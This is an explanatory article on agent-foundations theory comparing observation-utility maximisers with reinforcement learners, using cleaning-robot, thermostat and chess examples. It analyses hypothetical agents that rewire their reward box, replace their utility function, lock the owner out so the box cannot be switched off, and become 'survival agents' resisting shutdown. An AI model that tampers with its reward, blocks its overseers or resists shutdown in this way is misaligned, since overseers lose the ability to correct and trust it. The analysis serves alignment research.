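# Observation-utility maximisers and reinforcement learners: judging plans with the current reward box

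## Agents, rewards and the device that computes them

An observation-utility maximiser is a theoretical design for an artificial agent. It imagines the futures open to it, scores each one with its current utility function, and acts towards the future that scores best. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, compare it with a second design, which predicts the reward signal it will receive and acts to make that signal large. Daniel Dewey and Abram Demski, who wrote two of the main texts on the subject, call this second design a reinforcement learner. "Reward-output maximiser" is more exact, because a system trained with rewards need not plan this way.

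The two designs can act identically until the agent is able to alter the device that computes the score, at which point they act differently.

### Cycles and histories

The standard model divides time into cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent sends an action $y_k$ to its environment and then receives an observation $x_k$. For an agent that lasts $m$ cycles, the full string of actions and observations is $y_1x_1y_2x_2\ldots y_mx_m$, which Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, calls the interaction history. The notation $yx_{\le m}$ denotes the whole string, and $yx_{<k}$ denotes the part before cycle $k$. Other papers use $a$ for actions and $o$ for observations.

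*Optimal Agents* (Hay, 2005) uses a thermostat as a small example. The controller's action is 1 (heater on) or 0 (heater off), and its observation is a temperature reading. A cold room that warms up over three cycles might produce the history 1, 17, 1, 19, 0, 20.

A history can be recorded or imagined. At the start of cycle 3, the controller has recorded the first four of those numbers, and everything from its next action onwards is imagined. It plans by comparing the imagined continuations. With two heater settings and ten distinguishable readings, each cycle can go 20 ways, so five cycles allow 3.2 million histories.

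### Planning by expected value

To compare continuations, the planner needs a score and a probability for each. For each action it could take now, it multiplies each continuation's score by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total. Hay works through this for a robot that must find its owner a pet and has two options.

The owner values a turtle at 10, a cat at 5, no pet at 0 and a spider at −10. Under option 1, the robot finds a turtle with probability 0.60 and a spider with probability 0.40. Under option 2, it finds a cat with probability 0.80, a spider with probability 0.05 and no pet with probability 0.15.

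Option 1 comes to 0.60 × 10 − 0.40 × 10 = 2. Option 2 comes to 0.80 × 5 − 0.05 × 10 = 3.5. The robot takes option 2, even though a turtle is the best thing it could find and option 2 cannot produce one.

When the agent plans over more than one cycle, the calculation becomes a tree, called an expectimax tree. The planner scores the complete histories at the tips, then works back towards the present, taking the probability-weighted average of the branches where the environment moves and the best branch where the agent moves.

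Suppose, to extend Hay's example, that the robot can use a free cycle to look at what option 1 offers before choosing. With probability 0.60 it sees a turtle and takes it, for 10. With probability 0.40 it sees a spider and takes option 2 instead, with an expected value of 3.5. Looking first therefore has an expected value of 0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × 3.5 = 7.4, about double the best the robot could expect without looking. The value of gathering information follows from the expected-value calculation, so curiosity doesn't have to be programmed in separately.

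The general rule, with $S$ standing for whatever function supplies the score, is

$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k} \sum S(yx_{\le m})\, P(yx_{\le m} \mid yx_{<k}\,y_k)$$

The agent takes the action $y_k$ that gives the complete history the highest average score over all the ways the history might continue after that action. Both designs fit this template, and the dispute is only about what replaces $S$.

### AIXI

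Unlike the pet robot, which was given its probabilities, AIXI has to find its own. Marcus Hutter developed this idealised planner in the early 2000s, and it was the first planner for which people posed the question of reward tampering mathematically.

AIXI starts from every computer program that could be generating its observations. Each program gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. This weighting formalises Occam's razor. As the history grows, AIXI discards each program whose output contradicts it and predicts the future with the rest. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, note that under some assumptions this agent provably does reasonably well in every computable environment, even though it is uncertain which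 one it is in.

AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it. In a paper in the 2011 proceedings *Artificial General Intelligence*, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring observe that only incomputable agents are guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, and that this guarantee is useful for studying what agents could do at the limit. If AIXI goes wrong, the reason therefore can't be a lack of intelligence.

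In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend the model from rewards to utilities assigned to whole interaction histories. They must then decide how to treat hypotheses that predict only the first part of a history. Some theorists interpret the missing predictions as a chance that the agent dies.

### Reward and the reward box

The reward is a number inside the observation. Dewey writes it as a scalar $r_k$ that forms part of $x_k$, and Hay splits every input into the reward and everything else. Neither formalism specifies what produces the number.

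The reward box is whatever produces the reward in a built machine. It can be a circuit, a program or a person with a button. In the thermostat example, Hay scores each cycle as minus the squared distance between the room's temperature and the target, so with a target of 20 degrees, a room at 17 scores −9 and a room at 20 scores 0. If a small circuit computes this score from the thermometer's reading and sends it to the controller as its reward, that circuit is a reward box.

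A sufficiently capable controller with arms would have three ways to raise its reward. It could heat the room. It could hold a match near the thermometer, which is sensor tampering because it changes the observation that the box takes as input. Or it could open the casing and rewire the circuit, which is box tampering. The two kinds of tampering differ in how much reward they can produce. Under Hay's formula, no reading can score above 0, so a controller that fools the thermometer does exactly as well as one that heats the room perfectly. A rewired circuit has no such limit and can output a million.

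Hay's thermostat has none of these problems, because he assumes a perfect thermometer and builds the score into the agent's definition. They arise when we treat the thermostat's parts as physical objects.

### Agent functions and agent implementations

The mathematical model makes the strong but easily missed assumption that the agent and its environment exchange only actions and observations. Orseau and Ring call this assumption unrealistic because the agents exist "outside" the environment, unlike anything in our world.

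Dewey distinguishes an agent function from an agent implementation. An agent function is a mapping from an interaction history $yx_{<k}$ to an action $y_k$. It is a mathematical object, so physical events cannot alter it. An agent implementation is a physical structure that carries out such a function as long as the environment does not interfere. In each cycle it runs the function on the history it *recalls*, sends out the resulting action, then receives and records an observation. Every step can fail, because memory can degrade, the program can change, and the sensor can come loose. The machine's behaviour matches its function only until something like this happens.

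The reward box is part of the physical machinery, so the agent's actions might affect it whether it sits across the room or inside the same casing as the planner. Dewey allows that designers may engineer some parts of the world to their specification, but he does not let them define the whole environment as they please. A designer therefore cannot simply stipulate that the agent is unable to affect the box. Dewey concedes that the distinction between function and implementation may not be worth making for narrow systems. A chess program with no model of its own hardware, for example, will not take that hardware into account when it plans.

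This shift also changes the planning rule. AIXI's tree takes the best branch at each of the agent's later moves, which assumes that the same maximising process will still be running then. There is no guarantee of this in an implementation. Dewey, who credits the idea to Peter de Blanc, has the planner predict its own later actions by induction, so the probability $P$ covers future actions as well as future observations.

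In the pet robot example, the figure of 7.4 for looking first assumed that the robot would still choose sensibly afterwards. Suppose instead that looking has a one in ten chance of scrambling its program, after which it grabs whatever is in front of it. A scrambled robot gets a turtle with probability 0.60 and a spider with probability 0.40, for an expected value of 2. Looking first is then worth 0.9 × 7.4 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.86. A planner with AIXI's fixed model of itself would still compute 7.4. Dewey's planner correctly computes 6.86, which it can do only because it treats changes to its own machinery as events in the world, with probabilities and consequences. An agent that could not represent such changes could not plan to cause or prevent them.

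### The word "wireheading"

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats with electrodes in their brains would repeatedly press a lever to switch on the current. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, traces the term wireheading to these rats and says they neglected to eat so they could activate the wire. The term now covers almost any case where an agent gets its reward without doing what the reward was for, though authors disagree about which cases qualify.

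Box tampering seems the closest match for the rat's case, because the current bypasses the eyes, tongue and stomach and acts directly on the brain. But Hibbard uses "wireheading" for the delusion box, an imagined device with which an agent rewrites its own observations, and that is closer to sensor tampering. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise describes an agent that "wireheads" itself by hacking its input channel so that it observes only good things.

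Dewey instead uses the term "self-rewarding" for an agent that "hacks" its own rewards. He mentions the comparison with people who stimulate their pleasure centres with drugs, but thinks it is misleading in one respect, because pleasure leaves a person sated and less active, while a machine that maximises future reward would have no reason to slow down.

Some of this looseness comes from the model. If the reward is part of the observation, a device that rewrites observations can also rewrite the reward, so one act can be both kinds of tampering. The two are clearly distinct only where the observation arrives first and a box then computes the score from it, as in the thermostat with its circuit. So when an author claims that a design does or does not wirehead, it is worth checking which part of the apparatus the author assumes the agent tampers with.

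### Where the distinction comes from

Hay's *Optimal Agents* is the earliest relevant work. Dewey names it as the inspiration for his observation-utility functions and dates it 2007. However, the slides of Hay's talk are dated 27 September 2005, and the bibliographic record of Hay's thesis, which has the same title, also gives 2005. The later year may be that of a revised copy, since the file Dewey cites has "revamped" in its name.

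Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" followed in 2008, in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence. Dewey, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published "Learning What to Value" in the proceedings of the fourth conference, held at Google's headquarters in August 2011. The paper is six pages long, and much of what later authors cite from it is in a footnote. The same volume contains two papers by Orseau and Ring, one on agents that can modify their own code and one on the delusion box. Hibbard submitted his response to all three papers on 1 September 2011, and it appeared in 2012.

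Some years later, Demski wrote up a conversation with Scott Garrabrant in the post "Stable Pointers to Value: An Agent Embedded in Its Own Utility Function". The bibliography to MIRI's *Embedded Agency* lists it as a 2017 post on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the institute where Dewey had worked. Demski and Garrabrant later included the distinction in *Embedded Agency*, their longer treatment of agents that are part of the world they act on.

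## Two ways to plan with the same reward box

The general planning rule leaves open which function $S$ scores a complete history. *Learning What to Value* fills the gap in two ways. The reward-output maximiser chooses

$$y_k=\arg\max_{y_k}\sum_{x_k\,yx_{k+1:m}}(r_k+\dots+r_m)\;P(yx_{\le m}\mid yx_{<k}\,y_k)$$

and the observation-utility maximiser chooses

$$y_k=\arg\max_{y_k}\sum_{x_k\,yx_{k+1:m}}U(yx_{\le m})\;P(yx_{\le m}\mid yx_{<k}\,y_k)$$

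The agent is about to act in cycle $k$ of $m$. The sum runs over every way the history could continue, covering the next observation $x_k$ and all later actions and observations $yx_{k+1:m}$. As in the general rule, $P$ is the probability of a complete history, given the recorded part $yx_{<k}$ and the action being considered.

The equations differ only in the term before $P$. In the reward-output rule, $r_k$ is the number in the reward entry of the observation $x_k$, and the agent adds up these numbers from the current cycle to the end of its life. It leaves out past rewards because they are the same in every continuation and can't affect the choice. In the observation-utility rule, $U$ assigns one number to the whole history, including the past and the agent's own actions, and need not be a sum over cycles. For example, a designer could set $U$ to 1 if the house is clean on the last day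 and no vase broke along the way, and to 0 otherwise.

A reinforcement learner predicts its future rewards, so it can raise the total through any action that increases them, including altering the reward box with a screwdriver. An observation-utility maximiser predicts only the history and evaluates it with $U$, which is part of its decision rule. Its actions can change the history, and therefore the value, but the equation uses the same $U$ to evaluate every history.

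Dewey concludes that in the real world reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. Since that goal doesn't match human goals, he expects very capable agents of this kind to often work at cross-purposes with people. His argument applies even when the reward box is good. An engineer could build a box that judges perfectly whether a house is clean and connect it to a reward-output maximiser, and the machine's goal would still not be a clean house.

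### Predicting the box and using it

Dewey draws this contrast in equations that don't include hardware. Demski's post "Stable Pointers to Value" illustrates it by giving both agents the same physical reward box. The reward-output maximiser treats the box as one more object in the world and predicts what it will output. The observation-utility maximiser feeds each imagined future into the box now and compares the outputs.

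Demski compares this with the difference between using a word and mentioning it. The question "Will the kitchen be clean next year?" uses the word "clean", while "Will people call the kitchen 'clean' next year?" mentions it. Someone could change the answer to the second question to yes by persuading everyone that "clean" means "has four walls". The kitchen would be no cleaner, so the answer to the first question, which uses "clean" in today's sense, would still be no.

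A little notation makes the comparison exact. Let $o_t$ be the picture that a robot's camera takes on day $t$, and let $B_t$ be the function that the box computes on that day. The reward on day $t$ is then $r_t=B_t(o_t)$. A robot that plans on day 1 for $n$ days maximises the expected value of one of these totals:

$$\text{reward-output: }\sum_{t=1}^{n}B_t(o_t)\qquad\qquad\text{observation-utility: }\sum_{t=1}^{n}B_1(o_t)$$

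The dispute is entirely about that subscript. If nothing ever alters the box, $B_t$ equals $B_1$ on every day and the two totals are equal, so an observer could not tell the robots apart by watching them work.

The designs also differ in what the agent has to learn. Tim Tyler pointed this out in April 2011, in a Usenet discussion thread with the same title as Dewey's paper, *Learning What to Value*. Tyler argued that the designer can wire the goal in if the part that evaluates outcomes is inside the agent, whereas an agent with that part in its environment has to reverse-engineer the goal from the reward signal. However, the observation-utility maximiser must imagine future observations in enough detail for the box to score them.

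### A cleaning robot with ten days

Suppose a cleaning robot has ten days to run. Its reward box takes the day's camera picture and outputs 1 if the picture shows a clean room and 0 if it doesn't. Each day the robot works, it gets the room clean with probability 0.8, and the room is dirty again by the next morning. The robot could instead spend day 1 rewiring the box to output 1 every day from then on, whatever the camera shows.

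Working all ten days has an expected score of 10 × 0.8 = 8 for both planners. If the robot rewires the box and then idles, the reward-output maximiser predicts a reward of 0 on day 1 and 1 on each of the other nine days, for a total of 9, so it rewires the box. The observation-utility maximiser scores the same future with the box as it is on day 1. That future contains ten pictures of a dirty room, so the box returns 0 and the robot works instead.

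The rewiring plan scores 0 because the robot idles afterwards, but it would still score less than 8 if the robot went back to cleaning. Rewiring uses up a day, which leaves nine working days, worth 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 by the current box.

| Plan | Predicted reward | Score from the current box |
|---|---|---|
| Work for ten days | 8 | 8 |
| Rewire, then idle | 9 | 0 |
| Rewire, then work | 9 | 7.2 |

The reward-output maximiser doesn't always tamper. With $n$ days to run, rewiring yields $n-1$ and working yields $0.8n$, so rewiring wins when

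$$n-1>0.8n,\quad\text{that is, when } n>5.$$

Over five days, the two plans tie at 4. Over six, rewiring yields 5 and working yields 4.8. A tester who ran the robot for four days at a time would therefore see it keep cleaning, but the same planner would rewire the box if it had six days or more. If the ten-day robot only learns on the morning of day 7 that it can open the casing, it has four days left. Rewiring is then worth 3 and working is worth 3.2, so it keeps cleaning.

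If the robot cleans successfully with probability $p$, the threshold becomes $1/(1-p)$ days. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time would need a horizon of more than 20 days for tampering to yield more reward than cleaning, while one that succeeds half the time would need more than two. In this set-up, a robot that is worse at cleaning tampers at shorter horizons. These thresholds depend on the rewired box outputting only 1 a day. If the robot could make it output 2, tampering would yield 2 over a two-day horizon, compared with 1.6 for cleaning even with $p=0.8$.

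The observation-utility maximiser does not prefer to rewire and idle at any horizon. That plan is worth 0 by the current box however long it lasts, and a longer run only increases the value the robot would give up by choosing it.

The reward-output maximiser also doesn't stop once it has tampered. Dewey notes that such an agent would go on securing resources, because the rewards it is maximising are still in the future and could be interrupted. Suppose that each day after the rewiring, the owner has a one in ten chance of noticing and switching the box off for good. The expected reward from rewiring is then $0.9+0.9^2+\dots+0.9^9$, or about 5.5. This is less than the 8 from cleaning, so the robot would clean instead.

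In another version, the robot can also lock the door on day 2, after which the owner can't get in. It loses no reward by doing so, since the rewired box gives the day 2 reward whatever the robot does. The robot runs the one in ten risk only once and otherwise collects all nine rewards, so the plan is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is more than honest work is worth. The robot tampers here only because it can also lock its owner out.

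### Which function judges, and what it reads

Formally, a reinforcement learner is a special case of an observation-utility maximiser. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the usual reinforcement-learning set-up is the case where the utility of a history equals the last reward received, $u=r_t$. In Dewey's notation, the observation-utility rule makes the same choices as the reward-output rule when $U(yx_{\le m})=r_1+\dots+r_m$.

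Many other functions can serve the same role. In the proceedings edited by Schmidhuber and colleagues, Orseau and Ring treat reinforcement-learning, goal-seeking, prediction-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents as variants of one agent. That agent's behaviour depends on its prior over possible universes, its utility function, and how it weights the near future against the far future. Everitt and colleagues define the knowledge-seeker's utility as 1 minus the probability that the agent assigned to the history, so less probable histories have higher utility. If the history contains rewards, a large reward adds no more utility than an equally unexpected small one.

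So knowing that an agent plans with its current utility function isn't enough to tell whether it will tamper with its reward box. We also have to know whether the function depends on the reward entry of the history or on the rest, such as the pictures of the room.

Everitt and colleagues study which utility function an agent should use to judge plans when its actions can change that function. In their model, each action selects the agent's utility function for the next step, and $u_t$ is the function it holds at time $t$. Their "hedonistic" agent scores each future step $k$ with $u_{k+1}$, the function it will hold by then. Their "realistic" agent scores every future step with $u_t$, the function it holds when it chooses, and also accounts for how changing the function would affect its later behaviour.

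One example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves as strings, such as "Knight F3", and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward depends on whether the move was legal and on whether either side has just won. The agent's initial utility function returns the latest reward. The designer expects the agent to look for good chess moves, but a bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

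The hedonistic chess agent submits the command because every later position will then score 1 by the function it holds at that point, whatever happens on the board. The realistic agent doesn't submit it, even if it knows about the bug. Its future self would score 1 for any move, so it would have no reason to play well and would win fewer games. That future is worse by the function the agent holds now.

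Everitt and colleagues note in a footnote that their result covers changes to the agent's utility function, not whether the agent might rewrite the chessboard program to send a high reward when the agent isn't winning. The realistic agent's utility function returns the latest reward. A corrupted program would send a large reward, so the agent's current function rates that future highly. The agent can therefore keep its goal intact without ever winning a game of chess.

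Crossing the two distinctions gives four kinds of planner:

| | The function reads the reward entry | The function reads the rest of the history |
|---|---|---|
| The current function judges | A chess agent that keeps its utility function but gains by making the chessboard program send 1 | A cleaning robot that applies today's box to imagined pictures of the room, and gains nothing by rewiring it |
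| The future function judges | A chess agent that gains by replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1 | A robot that scores imagined pictures with whatever function it will hold by then, and gains by adopting one that gives every picture 1 |

Only the top right cell removes the gain from tampering with the box. Dewey and Demski mean this planner when they contrast observation-utility maximisers with reinforcement learners. A function in that column can also take the agent's actions into account. Everitt and colleagues consider this the main advantage of utility functions over rewards, because a designer can build the agent's conduct into the goal. For example, a function might give no credit for a clean picture on any day after the robot hung a poster in front of its camera. That only helps with tricks the designer has thought of, and falsified observations remain a problem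 for this cell.

Authors describe the same act so differently because the cleaning robot that rewires its box fits two cells of the table. If we count the box as part of the environment, the robot has kept a fixed function, "add up the rewards", and corrupted that function's input (top left). If we count the box as the robot's utility function, the robot has replaced its utility function and judged the plan by the replacement (bottom right). Since $r_t=B_t(o_t)$, both descriptions give 9, and the robot makes the same movements under either one.

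Everitt and colleagues distinguish wireheading from self-modification. They use "wireheading" only for an agent that subverts evidence or reward coming from the environment. This distinction works in their model because the model separates the agent from its environment, but with a physical machine, somebody has to decide where the boundary is.

### Whether the term excludes anything

If the reward-output maximiser is a special case, the worry is that everything else is too. A construction in Everitt and colleagues' paper seems to confirm this, although they use it to show that an agent can bring about any change in its behaviour by changing its utility function.

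For any policy $\pi$, a rule that fixes an action for each history, we can define a utility function $u^{\pi}$ that returns 1 when the latest action is the one $\pi$ prescribes and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows $\pi$ scores 1 at every step, which is the maximum, so it maximises $u^{\pi}$. By this construction, a robot that rewires its box is an observation-utility maximiser, and so is a robot that drives in circles, or even a brick if we count lying still as its action. The term doesn't seem to tell us much about an agent, because it applies whatever policy the agent follows.

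I think, rather, that the term is incomplete until somebody says *which* function the agent maximises.

 

Calling an agent "an observation-utility maximiser for the function in this box" rules out a lot of behaviour. The rewiring robot maximises the sum of its rewards, and it maximises "do whatever $\pi$ does", but it doesn't maximise $B_1$, which scores its plan 0 and cleaning 8. Nobody can write down $u^{\pi}$ without already knowing what the agent will do in every situation, so we can't use it to predict anything. But if we know that a robot maximises $B_1$, we can predict, before anyone hands it a screwdriver, that it won't rewire and idle.

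One can also try the translation in the other direction, turning every observation-utility maximiser into a reward-output maximiser, by defining the last reward as $U$ of the whole history and every earlier reward as 0, so that the rewards sum to $U$. But in Dewey's model a reward is part of an observation and comes from the environment. To implement this definition, an engineer would have to build a device that computes $U$ and sends the result to the agent. The agent would then be predicting the output of a device that it might be able to rewire, so the translation preserves the agent's choices only as long as the agent can't rewire the device.

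Curt Welch raised a more physical objection in the Usenet thread *Learning What to Value*. Any observation-utility maximiser that someone builds must contain hardware that calculates the expected value, so we can view it as two machines, one that calculates the value and one that picks actions to maximise the first machine's output. Welch concluded that Dewey's argument against reward maximisers applies to observation-utility maximisers too, whether we call the calculating hardware part of the agent or part of the environment.

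Welch is right about the hardware, but "maximise the output of that calculation" can mean two things. Suppose the robot has ten candidate plans. It can run the calculator on each of them now and carry out the plan with the highest number. If one of the plans is to rewire the calculator, the robot still scores it with the calculator as it is now. Alternatively, the robot can predict what the calculator will display next week and act to make that number high. Dewey's argument applies to the robot that predicts the display, and Welch's division into two machines doesn't show that every robot must work that way.

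The objection does show that an equation can't guarantee which of these an engineer ends up building. In the thread, Tyler didn't accept that all such systems wirehead, but he thought that ones like Dewey's probably would unless their designers took special care. Welch allowed that a designer might entangle the reward value with the rest of the machinery so thoroughly that the agent couldn't get at it without breaking itself. He also doubted that practical machines would plan by simulating futures at all, but that is a question about trained systems, not about these two rules.

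### AIXI with a general utility function

Hutter's original AIXI adds up rewards, so it belongs in the top left cell. Alex Mennen, Hibbard and Orseau each proposed versions with other utility functions. Wyeth and Hutter say theirs appears to be the first rigorous treatment of a general class of such functions. Part of their motivation is safety. They argue that AIXI would plausibly seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose, so it makes sense to look for agents whose final goals a user can specify.

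Their agent keeps AIXI's weighted mixture of hypotheses but doesn't need rewards from the environment. Instead, a utility function $u$ assigns a non-negative number to every history, finite or infinite. The value of a policy is the average of $u$ over the histories that the policy and the mixture produce, and the agent follows the policy with the highest value.

For some choices of $u$ there is no such policy. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an agent that can press a button once, and gets utility $1-1/t$ if it does so at time step $t$. Pressing at step 2 gives 0.5 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets 0. To exclude such cases, they require $u$ to be continuous, which roughly means that a long enough opening stretch of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. The utility in the button example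 is not continuous, because after a million steps without a press it could still end up as 0 or almost 1.

Discounting satisfies the requirement automatically. In Everitt and colleagues' model, each step's utility lies between 0 and 1 and is weighted $\gamma$ times as much as the previous step's. With $\gamma=0.9$, the total can't exceed 10, and everything after the first hundred steps can change it by less than 0.0003.

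With a general $u$, the designer must also decide what a history is worth if it stops, which matters if missing predictions are treated as a chance of death. With a sum of rewards, a history that stops is worth the rewards collected so far. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and is safe, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one in two chance of ending the interaction each time. With the steps weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. A designer who writes $u$ directly can value a stopped history differently. If the cleaning robot stops for good after three clean days, $u$ could count that as 3, or as 0 because the owner wanted ten.

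The built-in answer works badly when all rewards are zero or negative, because stopping then guarantees 0 from that point on, which is the best the agent can get. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter on suicidal behaviour in such agents. They suggest treating the missing predictions as ignorance instead of death, and scoring the missing part of a history as if the worst continuation happened. This removes the gain from stopping when rewards are negative, and gives the same values as the standard sum when rewards are non-negative and include 0. They concede that ignorance does not by itself justify such pessimism, but they also know of no strong argument that the missing predictions tend to match a real chance of death.

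No action in their model can replace $u$, so all of these agents judge plans by their current $u$. The designer's choice of $u$ determines which column of the table an agent belongs to. That choice can still be the sum of rewards, and an agent with that $u$ has the same reason as AIXI to rewire its reward box.

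## Why the current function gives no reason to replace it

Unlike Wyeth and Hutter's agents, a physical machine might be able to replace its utility function, because the function is a pattern in some memory, and an agent that can edit files or hold a soldering iron could overwrite the pattern. The argument that an observation-utility maximiser would leave it alone has three premises:

1. The agent ranks the futures open to it with the utility function it has now.
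2. It foresees that a different function would make it act differently later on.
3. Those later actions would score worse by the function it has now.

A plan that includes the replacement therefore ranks below the same plan without it, so the agent doesn't make the replacement. This is true even if the agent has no attachment to its function and the function has no clause about its own preservation. A robot that values only clean rooms will keep its function, just as it keeps its battery charged, because more rooms will be clean if it does.

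Dewey gives the argument in a footnote to *Learning What to Value*. He accepts that an observation-utility maximiser could modify the function it will use in future, but it chooses with its current function, which is unlikely to rate that modification as the best option. He applies the same reasoning to memory. For example, a robot about to break a vase could plan to delete the record so that it later gives the day the highest score, but its current function still counts the broken vase when it scores the plan.

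Omohundro (2007) had already argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of his conference presentation, describes a book-loving agent that accepts a malicious arsonist's suggestion to burn books. The agent would then work against its original goal, which is worse than neglecting it. Because a change to the code affects every later decision, Omohundro expects such agents to deliberate carefully and build a detailed model of their own workings before they modify themselves.

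He also doubts that barriers could prevent self-modification. A system given a revulsion against editing its source code could still build a second agent to run the modified computations, or add an interpreted layer on top of its code and edit that. If he is right, the goal is safe only when the agent itself prefers futures in which it keeps the goal.

### Choosing an easier function

Let $F_0$ be an agent's current function and $F_1$ a function that gives everything the maximum score. An agent that understands its own code might notice that switching from $F_0$ to $F_1$ scores low under $F_0$ but high under $F_1$. One might then expect a sufficiently self-aware agent to go through all the functions it could have and install the one that is easiest to satisfy. On this view, people don't do so only because they can't inspect or rewrite their own values, and perhaps because they happen to value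 staying as they are.

The agent has to choose before the switch, when it still ranks actions with $F_0$. It can calculate what $F_1$ would return, much as a vegetarian can work out that he would enjoy steak if he lost his scruples, but it doesn't use that number to choose.

The objection assumes that the agent wants as much utility as possible, whichever function produces it. We could build such an agent by giving it the goal "maximise whatever function is stored at this memory address", and it would install $F_1$. But $F_0$ doesn't refer to a memory address. If we assume that the agent wants an easier life, we could equally conclude that it would stop caring about utility altogether, since that would be easier still.

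The two scores also can't be compared directly, because utilities from different functions have no common unit. A researcher might watch two simulated agents, one that makes paperclips and one that studies jellyfish and black holes, and calculate a utility of 0.9 for the first agent's life and 0.6 for the second's, each by that agent's own function. This doesn't tell her which agent is better off, because she could double every utility in the second function without changing any of that agent's choices. For the same reason, "$F_1$ would give me 1 and $F_0$ only gives me 0.8" is not yet a reason to prefer $F_1$.

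Omohundro describes a chess robot for which the worry is justified. Its utility function is to maximise its internal count of wins, so it does better by incrementing the counter than by playing. Whether an agent tampers with its counter in this way therefore depends on how its designers set up its evaluation, and the question is which set-ups are safe.

### A model in which the agent can rewrite itself

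Everitt and colleagues model an agent that selects its next utility function along with each action. The action at step $t$ is $a_t=(\check a_t,u_{t+1})$, where $\check a_t$ is a world action such as vacuuming and $u_{t+1}$ is the next utility function. In a second version, the agent picks its next policy directly, so $a_t=(\check a_t,\pi_{t+1})$. An agent that does not modify itself picks $u_{t+1}=u_t$ or $\pi_{t+1}=\pi_t$.

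The agent's powers are deliberately exaggerated in the model, since it can make essentially any modification at any step without penalty. If an agent refrains from modifications under these conditions, a machine with fewer opportunities to make them will too.

Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here. A learning program that updates a table of action values after each move still follows one fixed rule from histories to actions. But a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has modified itself, because a different rule produces its actions from then on.

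An agent that can do this has to settle two things when it evaluates a plan: which utility function scores each future step, and whose choices it predicts for that step. Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic and realistic agents, and a third kind that they call ignorant, settle them differently:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}u_{k+1}\Big]\\
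\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}u_{t}\Big]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}u_{t}\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

Each function is evaluated on the history up to step $k$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}$ is an average over futures in which the present policy keeps choosing the actions, however the agent has modified itself. $\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}$ is an average over futures in which each successor chooses its own actions.

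Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, and the cleaning robot earns 0.8 a step by its current function while it keeps that function. It could install a replacement that returns 1 for every history. The replacement would take effect at the next step, so the robot would still clean during the step in which it made the change. After that, it would have no reason to clean, and its behaviour would earn only 0.1 a step by the old function.

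With this discount, a constant score of $c$ a step is worth $c/(1-0.9)=10c$ in total. Keeping the function is therefore worth 8 to all three agents. They disagree about replacing it:

| Agent | Function that scores the future | Whose choices the agent predicts | Replace | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one held by then | The present policy's | 10 | 8 |
| Ignorant | The one held now | The present policy's | 8 | 8 |
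| Realistic | The one held now | Each successor's | 1.7 | 8 |

The hedonistic robot counts 1 for each of the ten steps, for a total of 10. The ignorant robot scores the future with its old function but expects to go on cleaning as before, so it sees no difference between the plans. The realistic robot counts 0.8 for the current step and 0.1 for each of the nine later ones, for a total of $0.8+9\times0.1=1.7$.

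If the successor scored $c$ a step by the old function, the realistic robot would value the replacement at $0.8+9c$. A successor that cleaned almost as well, at 0.79 a step, would give a total of 7.91, so the robot would still refuse. But if a faster planning routine raised the score to 0.85, the total would be 8.45 and the robot should install it. The current function gives the robot a reason to reject only those self-modifications that lead to worse results.

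### Hedonistic agents modify themselves

Theorem 14 in Everitt and colleagues' paper shows that the hedonistic robot's behaviour is not specific to these numbers. Let $u'$ be the function that returns 1 for everything. After any history, no policy has a higher hedonistic value than the policy that always installs $u'$. This is because no step can score more than 1, so no total can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the policy that installs $u'$ reaches that total.

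The proof doesn't depend on what the robot does in the room afterwards. Everitt and colleagues note that the result therefore also holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its successor's behaviour. Such an agent could foresee every dirty room and would still install $u'$, because it will then be using $u'$ to judge those rooms and will give them the highest score.

The problem arises only if the agent can change its utility function. If it could change only its policy, the old function would still score every step, and the hedonistic agent would have nothing to gain.

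The agent's behaviour after the change is less certain. Everitt and colleagues' worst case is a "survival agent", which cares only about continuing to exist so that it can keep receiving its deluded rewards. They mention computer viruses as very simple survival agents, and even those can be hard to stop. In a milder case, the agent doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. They don't work out the conditions for each outcome, but the outcome depends partly on the value that the new function gives to a history that stops.

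This limits Omohundro's conclusion, because a hedonistic agent will give up its goal however intelligent it is. His argument that systems will become rational doesn't obviously help either. He points out that someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste resources travelling in circles, and he expects a self-improving system to remove such flaws. But a hedonistic agent needn't have circular preferences, since it consistently maximises its own future satisfaction. As Everitt and colleagues conclude, to get goal preservation we have to assume that the agent foresees the effects of self-modification and judges them by its current function.

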